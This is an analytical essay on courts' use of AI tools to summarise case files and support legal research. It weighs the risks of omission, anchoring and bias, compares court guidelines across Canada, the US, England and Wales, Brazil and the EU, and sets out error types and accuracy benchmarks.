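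Every sentence in both summaries is true, so a law clerk who checked them against the file would find no errors. But the first summary leaves out what the email said, which is reasonable only if an email cannot count as notice. The second leaves out the condition about the rent, and that condition may mean the tenant had not yet committed itself. A judge who reads only one of the summaries starts with an answer to a legal question that neither side has argued.

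Québec's courts tried to address this difficulty by allowing a "strictly descriptive" summary of a document or of testimony. The tool may report what somebody said or wrote, and in what order, in a form the judge can verify, but only the judge may determine what is relevant, decisive or credible. The bakery summaries show how hard this rule is to apply, because both look purely descriptive. The tool could include everything from a file of two emails and a letter, but it has to drop most of a 200-page file, and it needs some standard of relevance to do so.

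AI is easier to keep out of the substance of a case when the judge decides what to look for. For example, a judge might ask for every message before 1 March that mentions renewal, with page numbers, or pick ten documents and ask for them in date order. The tool may still miss a message, but a court can count errors of that kind.

Other senior judges are more relaxed about summaries. Richard Wagner, the chief justice of Canada, told Bronskill (2026) that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse the facts and the law with a view to a judgment. In the bakery case, a summary would do some of that analysis even if nobody asked for it. Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, also accepted in a June 2026 lecture that summaries can be useful. According to Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence*, she feared crude mistakes less than "an attractive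 formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis".

The best reply is that judges do not depend on the summary alone. The judge will hear the landlord's lawyer quote the condition about the rent and the tenant's lawyer quote the rest of the email. This is a safeguard when both sides have competent lawyers and the judge reads what they wrote. It is much weaker if the tool has condensed the lawyers' arguments too, or if the baker has no lawyer. A court could strengthen the safeguard by showing the parties the summary before the hearing, as some US courts do with tentative rulings.

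### Starting from somebody else's draft

One risk of using AI on the substance of a case is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A Los Angeles judge, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously because of rules on judicial conduct, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis" if an AI tool supplied it. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in a Canadian online legal magazine, describes the change that comes with using AI as a move from author to editor. An editor improves the existing text but may never think of an argument it omits.

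One step in the Québec guideline's optional checklist for judges deals with anchoring. Judges check whether they formed an analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of it, and avoided using generated text as the starting point for their reasons. This is sensible, but it uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, because judges have to read the file to analyse it. The courts accept that loss of time, and warn judges that checking can cancel out an apparent gain in efficiency. People in the queues described earlier wait longer as a result, and the guideline does not weigh that delay against the protection from anchoring.

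Defenders of the tools point out that a law clerk's memo also anchors a judge, as does a well-written brief from whichever side the judge reads first.

### Law clerks make mistakes too

Judges have relied for generations on summaries by other people, who have political views, gaps in their knowledge and bad days. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, as quoted in Slaw's *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, forbids judges to delegate decisions "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program". Supporters of AI can fairly ask why using a program's summary would break that rule if using a clerk's does not.

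They can also repeat the argument of Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, that a court can test a machine for bias more easily than it can test a person. *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, a column by the law professor Amy Salyzyn, describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote reference letters using words such as "expert" and "integrity" for men and "beauty" and "delight" for women. Salyzyn worries that similar wording could slip into a summary of facts and that a human reviewer would not notice it, since no single word is false. But a court could check for it by having a tool summarise old files twice, with the parties' names and sexes swapped the second time, and comparing the wording. This test would be harder to run on a law clerk, who would remember the files from the first round.

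*Judge AI* (2026) shows both the strength and the limits of such testing. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT to decide versions of an appeal that varied in which way the precedent pointed and how sympathetic the defendant was. They suspected that the high failure rate of appeals was leading GPT to uphold convictions too readily, so they told it to answer as a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right. Its answers then differed from the trial court's decision much more often when precedent called for a reversal, as intended, but they now also varied with how sympathetic the defendant was (p = 0.012). The researchers call this effect slightly stronger than the one an earlier experiment found in human judges (p = 0.025), but the comparison is loose because p-values depend on the number of answers as well as the size of the effect.

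The experiment supports the case for testing, because nobody could have put the same appeal to the same human judge that many times. It also means that a court's test results hold only for the instructions it tested. If the vendor rewrites those instructions to fix one fault, the court has to check for new ones.

Opponents have three answers, of unequal strength, to the comparison with clerks. One is that a judge can ask a clerk who read the file, "Did you see the email of 27 February?" and learn from the answer whether the clerk missed the email or thought it irrelevant. A chatbot will answer too, but Sharp warned that an explanation generated afterwards is not necessarily the reason for the original output. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a judge who works with the same clerk for a year learns what that clerk tends to overlook.

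The judge answers for the decision whether a clerk or an AI tool helped prepare it, and Québec's courts say explicitly that a judge may not blame an error on the tool. But the incentives to be careful beforehand differ. A clerk wants a good reference and has to face the judge after a mistake, whereas a court can penalise a software company only through its contract.

The most serious difference between clerks and a shared AI tool is that clerks vary. Suppose that 100 law clerks each handle ten lease renewals a year, and that five of them wrongly believe an email can never count as written notice. Their mistake affects 50 cases out of 1,000. If every chambers uses one tool with the same fault, it affects all 1,000. If the chance that the tool has this fault is 5%, the expected number of affected cases is also 50, but the mistake is harder to notice because the results look consistent across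 chambers. When clerks disagree, similar cases come out differently, so lawyers notice and somebody appeals.

One advantage of a shared error is that a court can correct it everywhere at once, provided somebody finds it. Good testing therefore matters more for a tool than for any single clerk.

*Resisting the Echo Chamber* extends the worry to the development of the law, which in common law countries depends partly on judges reaching their conclusions by different routes. The column cites research in which essays by different companies' models converged on a smaller set of arguments than human writers used. Learned Hand, the tool being trialled in Los Angeles, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the research suggests that mixing suppliers may add less variety than one would hope. However, the research concerned essays, and nobody has yet shown the same narrowing in judgments.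 Some uniformity is also welcome, since people with the same case should get the same result.

### Prison, race and the missing lawyer

The objections are strongest in criminal cases. The Los Angeles court uses Learned Hand mainly for civil motions, but its contract also covers motions to suppress, which decide what evidence the prosecution may use, and requests for relief after conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called this his greatest concern. He fears that an error could send an innocent person to prison or let a guilty one go free. He thinks AI is better suited to routine, repetitive tasks, and does not oppose it altogether. Both he and the public defender's office, who rarely agree on much, want it kept away from decisions like these.

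The public defender's objection concerns California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias. Courts are handling a surge of petitions under the act. According to a judge who attended a presentation in March, two colleagues who lead the criminal branch said the tool could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. The judge called the idea "outrageous". A second judge would not trust the tool even to summarise such a petition.

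Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in these cases, said their racially loaded language was far beyond anything AI could handle. A court could test this claim about AI's ability by asking experienced lawyers to mark a tool's readings of old transcripts. Until somebody does, neither she nor the vendor has evidence of how well the tool would perform.

The procedure is a better reason for her caution. Prisoners send their petitions directly to the court, which appoints a lawyer only if it finds that a petition has merit. So at the first stage, nobody on the petitioner's side is likely to notice that a summary has left out the prosecutor's remark on which the claim depends. The reply from the lease case, that the lawyers will correct the omission, does not apply here.

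Research on bias also supports keeping AI out of the substance of a case, though less directly. *Resisting the Echo Chamber* describes a study that had ChatGPT write more than 140,000 legal memos and found that it systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the prompt took the defence's side. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) offers one explanation. Models learn from large numbers of criminal judgments, in which the account of the facts is often the prosecution's narrative, written to justify a finding of guilt. Both works concern systems that recommend or predict an outcome, so a tool that only summarises might show less of this bias and would need to be tested separately.

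Klapper and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, deny any plan to use the tool on Racial Justice Act petitions. A court spokesperson confirmed that the contract would permit it but said that nothing had begun. Klapper said that a version for these petitions would have to be evaluated for bias and developed jointly with the court, and that he was more hesitant about criminal cases in general. But delay is hardest on people in prison, some of whom have good claims, and finding those claims faster would help them a lot. Using a tool to move promising petitions up the queue would be safer than using it to draft refusals, because a person would still read any petition the tool overlooked.

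### How much the Québec guideline leaves to use

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law and policy easier to use, agrees with Québec's courts that humans should do the judging. In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he objects to the form of the courts' guideline, which he calls "a list of prohibitions and risks". He says good guidance would also tell judges how to use the technology. He thinks a summary that doesn't single out what matters wastes AI's main strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies.

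The headline is overstated, since the guideline has a section on permitted uses and the courts commit to training. But the guideline restricts those uses considerably. A judge may not give a tool confidential or identifying data, notes on a current case, or anything protected by law or a court order. Judges should also check the content, origin and format of a party's document for hidden instructions before giving it to a tool, though Shniger points out that the guideline does not explain how. A judge who wanted a descriptive summary of a witness statement would have to remove the names, inspect the file, run the tool and then verify every line, which would usually take longer than reading the statement.

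Shniger's preferred use also shows why the courts were cautious. If a tool lists two different dates that a witness gave for the same meeting, the judge can look up both passages and decide whether the difference matters. But a tool that describes the witness's account as inconsistent has started to assess credibility. A page of worked examples, showing that a judge may ask for conflicting dates but not for a view on whether the account is consistent, would help more than another warning to abstain.

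Some of these restrictions exist because Québec's courts lack a secure tool. If the courts obtain one, they can relax the rules on confidential data, and judges could submit whole exhibits for a descriptive summary. Every judge with access would then face, in practice, the question raised by the bakery's emails.

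## The case for limited use under court rules

A third position lies between adopting AI tools wherever they save time and keeping them away from the substance of cases. Its supporters want court systems to approve products centrally, sort tasks by the harm an error could do, and keep a named person responsible for each piece of work. They accept that a summary can influence a decision, but think rules can contain the risk. Their success depends on what the rules require of a clerk's office and how much the parties learn about its use of AI.

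### The Canadian Judicial Council's three lists

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, set out general principles in 2024. The first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) opens with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. In Mach's survey, eleven courts said the guidelines had shaped their judges' approach. But Escott, in *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, found them "high-level and aspirational". Courts were expected to track the impact of their AI tools but got no explanation of how to do so, and little help in choosing a tool or deciding whether it suited the work.

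The council's second edition, published on 20 October 2026, is more practical. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that its stated aim has moved from raising awareness of the risks to encouraging judges to use AI in line with judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, describes the Canadian Judicial Council's three lists of AI uses. Appropriate uses include administrative help, organising documents, chronologies of uncontested facts, polishing a text the judge has written, and summaries that somebody then checks. The council requires independent verification for high-risk uses, such as finding inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, and translating draft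 reasons. Judges may not put court documents into tools outside the court's control, or use AI to settle questions of law or fact, assess credibility, exercise discretion, or decide guilt or sentence.

Summarising is therefore on the most permissive list, along with correcting a judge's prose, provided somebody checks the result. The council's classification is reasonable if the checker compares the whole summary with the whole filing, which is the only way to find an omission. Checking only that each sentence has support would miss omissions, and both summaries of the bakery's lease would pass.

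Summarising is also hard to separate from finding inconsistencies, since reporting a witness's conflicting dates already identifies an inconsistency. Chronologies raise a similar problem, because somebody has to decide which facts are uncontested before the tool starts. In the bakery case, the parties agree that the tenant sent an email on 27 February but dispute whether it was a notice of renewal. The timeline may therefore include the entry "tenant emails landlord" but not "tenant gives notice".

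The council sorts uses by the type of task, which is easy for staff to follow but ignores what is at stake in the case. Summarising a request to move a hearing date falls into the same category as summarising a prisoner's petition. A court could add a second test based on what the person stands to lose and whether a lawyer on each side will see the result. It might then allow summaries of civil motions between represented parties and require a full reading of any petition from someone without a lawyer.

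Both the council's text and the stricter provincial guideline apply to judges of Québec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, so a summary has to be purely descriptive as well as checked. A comment under Escott's column points out that the council has limited authority over how courts work and each court decides how its judges use AI.

### What other rules require of a clerk's office

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee as general, non-technical suggestions for judges, chambers staff and other personnel. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions and independent verification of all output. It also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff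 may use locally approved tools. The courts intended the guidance as a temporary measure while they worked on permanent policy.

Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, in effect since September 2025, requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a written policy. The rule covers use by court staff for any purpose and by judges for work other than deciding cases. A separate, non-binding standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. A research attorney who uses AI to write a memo on a motion must therefore follow the court's policy, while a judge who uses the same tool to decide that motion comes under the non-binding standard.

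New York's interim policy, from October 2025, covers judges and all other state court employees. They may use only AI products on a central list, and only after training. They also may not put filings, even public ones, into any AI program that does not run on a private model. This rule is stricter than a ban on confidential data, but easier to follow, because a court clerk does not have to decide whether an exhibit is sensitive.

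The judiciary in England and Wales revised its AI guidance in late 2025. *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* (Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans, 2025) describes the revision as another step in the courts' "cautious engagement" with AI. The guidance lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task and advises against using AI for legal analysis. It also covers judges' clerks and other support staff, and recommends that judges discuss with them how they use the tools.

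Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted national rules on AI in March 2025 as Resolution 615. Their central principle, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, is that judges may use AI to support their work but remain responsible for the final decision. The resolution treats it as high-risk to use AI to weigh evidence or draw conclusions about how a legal rule applies to particular facts. It treats using AI to produce supporting text for a judge's decision as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. The resolution is therefore more permissive about drafting than the Canadian lists.

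| Rules | Who they cover | Permitted tools | Confidential data | Duty to verify | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Judicial Council, 2026 | Federally appointed judges | For court documents, only tools under the court's control | No court documents in outside tools | Yes, with an independent check for high-risk uses | Courts evaluate tools before deployment and monitor them afterwards |
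| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | Judges, chambers staff, other personnel | Each court may approve its own | Recommendations on confidentiality and security | Recommended for all output | The Administrative Office's letter mentions none |
| California rule 10.430 | Court staff; judges outside their role in deciding cases | Each court decides | None in public AI systems | Reasonable steps | None |
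| New York interim policy, 2025 | Judges and all other employees | Central list | No confidential data or filings in tools without a private model | Yes | Central approval, without a set accuracy test |
| England and Wales guidance, 2025 | Judges, their clerks and support staff | No closed list; the judiciary provides Microsoft's Copilot Chat | None in public chatbots | Yes, before anyone relies on the output | None for individual users |
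| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Judges and court staff | Court tools first; private ones on conditions | No sealed data in outside tools unless anonymised | Yes, by a human | Impact assessment, audits and monitoring for high-risk systems |

All six texts call for the user to check the output, but only the Canadian and Brazilian ones clearly call for the court to test the tool. Verification appears to require few extra resources from the court, because the law clerk who does it is already reading the file. It is also a poor way to learn how often a tool fails. If 20 law clerks each produce ten summaries a month and one summary in 20 omits a material point, the court receives ten faulty summaries a month, but each clerk produces only about one every two months. Even a clerk who catches the omission may attribute it to a bad scan. Someone has to collect the errors to see the pattern, and a duty to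 verify does not by itself assign anyone to do that.

### Approving a tool and answering for it

The case for central approval is strongest on security, which individual clerks can't easily judge from a product's home page. When Québec's Superior Court chose AI tools for a pilot with volunteer judges, its criteria included keeping data in Canada and preventing the supplier from training its models on what judges typed. According to Mach's survey, the court also wanted tools that could not open users' files automatically and that it could restrict to approved sources. It required advice from cybersecurity experts beforehand.

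Approving a product doesn't control what people use it for. Everyone in British Columbia's public service, including court staff, has access to Microsoft Copilot with enterprise encryption, but the province's Court of Appeal bars its law clerks from using generative AI to support judicial work, with a few exceptions. The software can't distinguish permitted tasks from prohibited ones, so the rule depends on clerks knowing and following it.

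Small courts may also be unable to afford the process. Québec's Court of Appeal told Mach that evaluating, buying and securely deploying these tools takes considerable resources, and that its own are "more than limited". The Superior Court had no AI expert of its own. It also found that a tool's behaviour can change when the supplier updates the underlying platform, so the expense continues after approval. If each of Canada's 51 courts ran its own evaluation, many would do it badly. They could share one security evaluation and a common set of test files, and each court could then test the tools on the kinds of case it handles.

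The rules also need more detail on responsibility. Under the US interim guidance, both the people who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable. Canada's Federal Court had already extended its principles to law clerks in December 2023. Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* reports that the court promised to be fully accountable to the public for any use of AI in its decisions, and to make judges and law clerks aware that they need to verify output.

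A court that uses a summarisation tool needs one named person responsible for the tool and another for each memo. The judge is legally responsible for everything, but relying on that alone is a weak way to prevent errors. Suppose a court approves a tool for civil motions, a law clerk uses it on a criminal petition, and the summary omits the main ground. The clerk broke the rule, and the judge relied on the result. Now suppose the clerk instead used it on a civil motion the week after an update made it drop footnotes. Whoever approved the tool and failed to retest it was best placed to prevent that error. If the court names only the judge, nobody has the job of noticing the update.

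### The EU's line between research and administration

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that binds all member states, sorts court tasks by risk. It attaches legal duties to a list of high-risk uses, which includes systems meant to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) excludes purely ancillary administrative activities that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff.

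Software that enters routine documents on a docket usually counts as administrative, while a research tool that answers a judge's question about the law counts as high-risk. The Act does not mention summaries of case files, but a tool that condenses filings for a judge or law clerk is probably high-risk too, because it selects the facts they start with, and that choice can affect the outcome of a case.

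Suppliers could argue that a tool which only condenses documents, and never applies the law, falls outside the entry, because the entry joins researching, interpreting and applying with "and". That reading would also exclude pure research tools, which is hard to reconcile with an entry that lists research first.

They have a better argument in article 6(3), which exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or one merely preparatory to an assessment. The recitals' examples of preparatory work include file-handling software that indexes, searches and processes text. A summary is also preparatory in the ordinary sense, since the judge still has to assess the case. But if the judge reads the summary in place of the exhibit, it is hard to argue that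 the summary has no material influence. The exemption fits a tool that finds every message mentioning renewal better than one that describes what those messages mean.

The answer also depends on what the supplier says the product is for. A company that sells an "AI clerk" for memos and orders will struggle to describe it as filing software. The maker of a general chatbot may not intend it for courts, but a court that tells its staff to use it on case files could change its intended purpose and, under article 25, take on the supplier's duties. Those duties include risk management, technical documentation and ensuring appropriate accuracy, and few courts could fulfil them. A court that buys a high-risk tool has lighter obligations, such as assigning trained people to oversee it, monitoring it and assessing its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

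None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU adopted in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems they are already using by then, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. Language models change so often that a court should not plan on the later date.

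Canadian guidance defines risk differently from the EU. Federal Judicial Affairs Canada's advice for courts groups legal analysis and research with administrative functions as "lower-risk areas of use". It leaves out decision-making and evidence because of their additional complexities. The Action Committee (2026), a national body on court modernisation, reports that Canadian courts and tribunals treat AI as one tool among others. Legal research that is lower-risk in Canada is probably high-risk in the EU, because the Canadian test is whether the tool makes the decision, while the EU test is whether it helps a judge to reach one. The EU test fits summarisation tools better, because they never make decisions and the main danger is that they influence the judge.

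### Whether to tell the parties

The hardest dispute is whether a court should tell the parties that it used AI to summarise their case. The Canadian Judicial Council treats individual judges and institutions differently. According to Mach, judges will not typically have to disclose their own use of AI, any more than their use of law clerks, legal researchers or translation software. Courts, however, must be transparent about which tools they use and ready to explain how these were "evaluated, approved, governed and secured". A litigant could therefore find out that the court has a summarisation tool and how the court chose it, but not whether anybody used it on her case.

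California's narrower rule requires disclosure only when the final version of a work that the court provides to the public consists entirely of AI output. The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside counties, where Learned Hand is being tested, likewise require disclosure only for documents written entirely by AI. If a research attorney rewrites one sentence of a ten-page AI draft, California's rule no longer applies to it. The rule also doesn't cover summaries that stay in chambers, because the court does not provide them to the public. This kind of rule might cover a press release or a web page, but it would rarely cover documents that could change the result of a case.

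Under the US federal guidance, users should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, so practice can differ between judges' chambers. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Brazil's rules let judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision it helped them draft, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically.

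The EU may end up with the strongest duty to tell litigants about these tools. Under article 26 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must inform them. If a summarisation tool is high-risk, courts will have to tell individual litigants about it once the duties apply. This duty won't apply if the supplier successfully claims the exemption for preparatory tasks, so whether a summary is "preparatory" also affects what litigants are entitled to know.

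A British judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed his use of AI in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), although no rule required him to. The case, in the First-tier Tribunal, concerned whether the tax authority should hand over certain documents. McNall wrote in his decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides on its own secure system, to summarise the papers. He said he had treated the summaries only as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He also said that he had not used AI for legal research and that he had evaluated the arguments himself.

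McNall also explained why this application suited the tool. It was a separate point of case management, he decided it on written submissions without a hearing, and nobody's honesty was in question. These reasons are useful to other courts because they describe the case as well as the task.

However, the parties learned about the summaries only when they received the decision, too late to correct them. His statement gave them reason to trust his method, but they could check very little because it did not show what the summaries had left out. An appeal to find out more would have been expensive.

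Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has disclosed his use of AI in more general terms. He told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that he feeds filings into an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. His law clerks would otherwise spend up to an hour on the chronology. *Judging AI* (2025) uses a voting-rights trial he presided over, with thousands of pages of evidence, as an example of how the tools might ease a judge's heaviest work. A lawyer who reads the news now knows what may happen to a filing in his court, but a party who represents herself probably does not, and neither learns which timeline he used in their case.

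Some courts place stricter requirements on the parties' use of AI than on their own. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench requires anyone who prepares filed material with AI to indicate how they used it. In British Columbia's Provincial Court, a party who fails to disclose the extent of their AI use when a judge asks may face a costs order or contempt proceedings. Some difference is justified, since parties argue for their own interests and judges publish reasons that a higher court can review. But those reasons show what the judge considered, and rarely reveal that a summary left out an email before the judge began work on the case.

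Courts could lose public trust whether or not they disclose their use of AI. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, told Axios (*May (A)I approach the bench?*, 2026) that AI could add great value to the federal courts but also undermine confidence in them when it is already at a historic low. A notice of AI use on every judgment might make people doubt sound decisions. But a court that doesn't disclose its use and later has to admit to a faulty summary will find it harder to persuade people that its other summaries were reliable.

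### How far the comparison with a law clerk holds

The argument against disclosure depends on the comparison with law clerks. Judges don't publish their clerks' memos, and few lawyers think they should. Confidentiality lets a clerk write that the better-known lawyer has the weaker argument, and lets the judge change her mind without having to explain an early draft.

A party's right to respond to material that influences the court sets a limit on this. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Vermeulen v Belgium* (1996) that parties must be able to comment on all evidence and observations submitted to influence the court's decision. In *Reinhardt and Slimane-Kaïd v France* (1998), a judge at France's Court of Cassation had prepared a report and a draft judgment. The advocate-general, who gives that court an independent opinion, received both before the hearing, but the appellants did not.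 The European court found the procedure unfair because of this imbalance. It did not require judges to open all their working papers to the parties.

An AI summary that draws only on the file and stays with the judge and her staff closely resembles a clerk's memo, so the Canadian council's comparison is sound on this point. The parties have already seen everything in the summary. They might object to its emphasis, but they could do the same with a clerk's memo, which the law does not let them read.

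It stops working when the tool adds information from outside the record. Suppose the summary of the bakery's file adds that the landlord has accepted renewals by email from other tenants. The language model might have taken this from a news story or another case in the court's system, or invented it. The landlord has had no chance to deny it. A law clerk who looked up the landlord's other tenants would be investigating facts outside the record, which US judicial ethics rules generally forbid, but would at least know the source. A court should therefore tell the parties about any outside fact that remains in the judge's reasoning, whether a person or a tool found it. The court should treat an authority that neither side cited similarly if it may decide the case.

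Human clerks and AI tools also differ on conflicts of interest. US federal law clerks must stay away from cases in which they have a personal or financial stake. If Microsoft is a party and the judge's summary comes from Copilot, the other side has a reasonable interest in knowing that, even if nobody suspects Microsoft of interfering. A public list of the court's tools would be enough for the other side to raise the question. The general openness the council asks for works well here, provided that the list names products and tasks and that people without lawyers can find it.

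A list doesn't help a party whose main point is missing from a summary. In *Invisible judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) describes every ruling as built on "micro-judgments" about framing and assumptions, which AI can hide if judges use it poorly. She is a US federal judge, though her essay appears on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. A clerk makes such choices too, but the judge can question the clerk about them. A judge who has read the submissions herself can catch a bad framing, so the party loses little by not seeing the summary. But if she relied on the summary for part of the file, the parties may be the only people who can say what is missing.

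This suggests a narrower duty than putting a notice on every judgment. Whenever a judge will rely on a summary instead of reading a submission or exhibit in full, the court could show the summary to the parties and allow each of them a page to correct it. This would add a few days' delay and cause some pointless disputes over wording. For a person without a lawyer, a page of plain text that they can correct may be more useful than a policy on the court's website.

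Such a duty is weak because it relies on judges to admit how much they read, and those who read least have most reason not to say so. Brazil's automatic record is useful because it does not depend on anyone's honesty. If a court also stored the summary, the source files and the version of the tool, an appeals court could compare the summary with the filing when a party complained that the judge had overlooked something, although it would still have no record of how much of the filing the judge had read.

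## How accurate the summaries and research answers are

An appeals court that compared a summary with the filing could find several kinds of error. Each kind needs a different check, and a low rate of one doesn't mean the others are rare. For example, a tool that never invents a witness may still leave out the testimony that decides the motion.

### Seven errors in one motion

In an invented dispute, a dairy buys a pump, which arrives on 3 May. Under the contract, the buyer must report any defect in writing within 30 days, "except a defect that a reasonable inspection would not reveal". The dairy complains on 20 June and refuses to pay. The seller sues and asks for summary judgment, arguing that the complaint came too late.

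The seller states in the motion that the dairy knew about a leak in May. The exhibits include a mechanic's report of a crack inside the pump's sealed housing and a deposition in which the dairy's manager says, "I may have seen some water in May." The seller also cites *Hale v. Orton*, an invented case in which a buyer lost his claim because he waited a year to complain.

| Error | What the tool writes | What is wrong | What a checker needs |
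|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "The seller's engineer testified that the pump was sound." | No engineer testified | The list of witnesses |
| Misquotation | The manager said, "I saw water in May." | Her words were "I may have seen some water" | The page of the deposition |
| Real case, wrong holding | "Under *Hale*, notice after 30 days is always too late." | The buyer in *Hale* waited a year | The decision |
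| Omission | Nothing about the mechanic's report | The crack may fall under the exception for hidden defects | The whole filing |
| Allegation as finding | "The dairy knew about the leak in May." | Only the seller says so | The page of the motion |
| Lost qualification | "The buyer must report any defect within 30 days." | The exception has gone | The clause in the contract |
| Outdated law | "By statute, late notice ends the buyer's claim." | The legislature has since changed the statute | The current statute |

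All seven errors can happen by accident, and a party can cause some of them on purpose through the text of a filing. A reader who has only the summary can catch very few of them, because a false sentence with a name and a page number looks just like a true one. The flat statement that the dairy "knew" should still make a law clerk ask who says so, and a date from before the sale would be an obvious warning.

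The clerk can check for most of these errors by comparing a sentence in the summary with the page or decision behind it. For outdated law, the clerk also has to check whether a later court or legislature has changed the rule, because the old decision won't show that. Omissions are the hardest to catch because the summary contains no sentence to check. If the summary leaves out the mechanic's report, the exception for hidden defects seems irrelevant and the seller seems to win.

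Real filings contain similar mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a litigant who cited a real US Supreme Court decision, *Chambers v. NASCO*, for a quotation that does not appear in it. In another case, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about defamation claims that it does not contain.

### What retrieval and links can fix

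Retrieval reduces fabrication because the model has real passages to work from, and the software can block any citation missing from its database.

The tools still misdescribe real cases, but links make these errors easier to catch. A linked source can also support what the tool says and still be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether a source supports a legal claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case. If *Hale* comes from another state, the link may work and the description may be right, but the court hearing the pump case does not have to follow it.

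Links from a summary to the filing cannot show that the summary is complete, because they cover only what the summary mentions. If a summary omits a mechanic's report, for example, no link leads to that report. A program could list the pages that no link reaches, but if the summary of a 200-page motion has 30 links, that list would contain at least 170 pages, most of which probably don't matter.

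### How researchers count errors

To measure omissions, a tester needs a list of the points a good summary should contain. Suppose two experienced law clerks read the pump motion and agree on 20 material points. The tool's summary makes 16 statements, of which 14 match points on the list. Its precision, the share of its statements that match, is 14 ÷ 16, or 87.5%. Its recall, the share of listed points it covers, is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 78% here.

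The combined score is convenient for ranking tools, but a court needs both precision and recall, because a clerk can check an extra statement in a minute but may never notice a missing one. Precision also needs careful interpretation, because a statement that isn't on the list may be true but unimportant.

This simple count gives the mechanic's report the same weight as the pump's serial number. Severity weights can correct that. If the report counts for 10 and each of the other 19 points for 1, a summary that misses only the report has a weighted recall of 19 ÷ 29, or 66%, instead of 95%. A summary that misses only the serial number scores 97%. Setting the weights requires a legal judgment about what matters, so two graders may set them differently.

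The percentage of points on which two graders agree can be misleading because they would agree on some by chance. Suppose each grader marks 90% of points as correct, and they give the same mark to 85% of all points. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82%. Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (85 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement.

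Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had this problem when they asked two AI models to grade the severity of details in medical consultations. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them. The second comparison also used a different pair of models and more items, so the criteria may not explain the whole increase. A court that asks staff to mark omissions as "serious" should still define the word first.

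The list of correct points can contain errors. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written as model answers and found that every one differed from the consultation transcript in at least one material way.

### Research tools

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford ran the best-known test of commercial legal research tools. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the products with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though their makers advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. The study tested an earlier generation of products, so a court should not quote its figures for a tool it might buy today.

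A later Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested the newer features that Westlaw and its competitor LexisNexis sell for comparing the law of all fifty states. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) It also tested STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped to build. The study used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor had answered in a survey of state law that takes a team more than six months.

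| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

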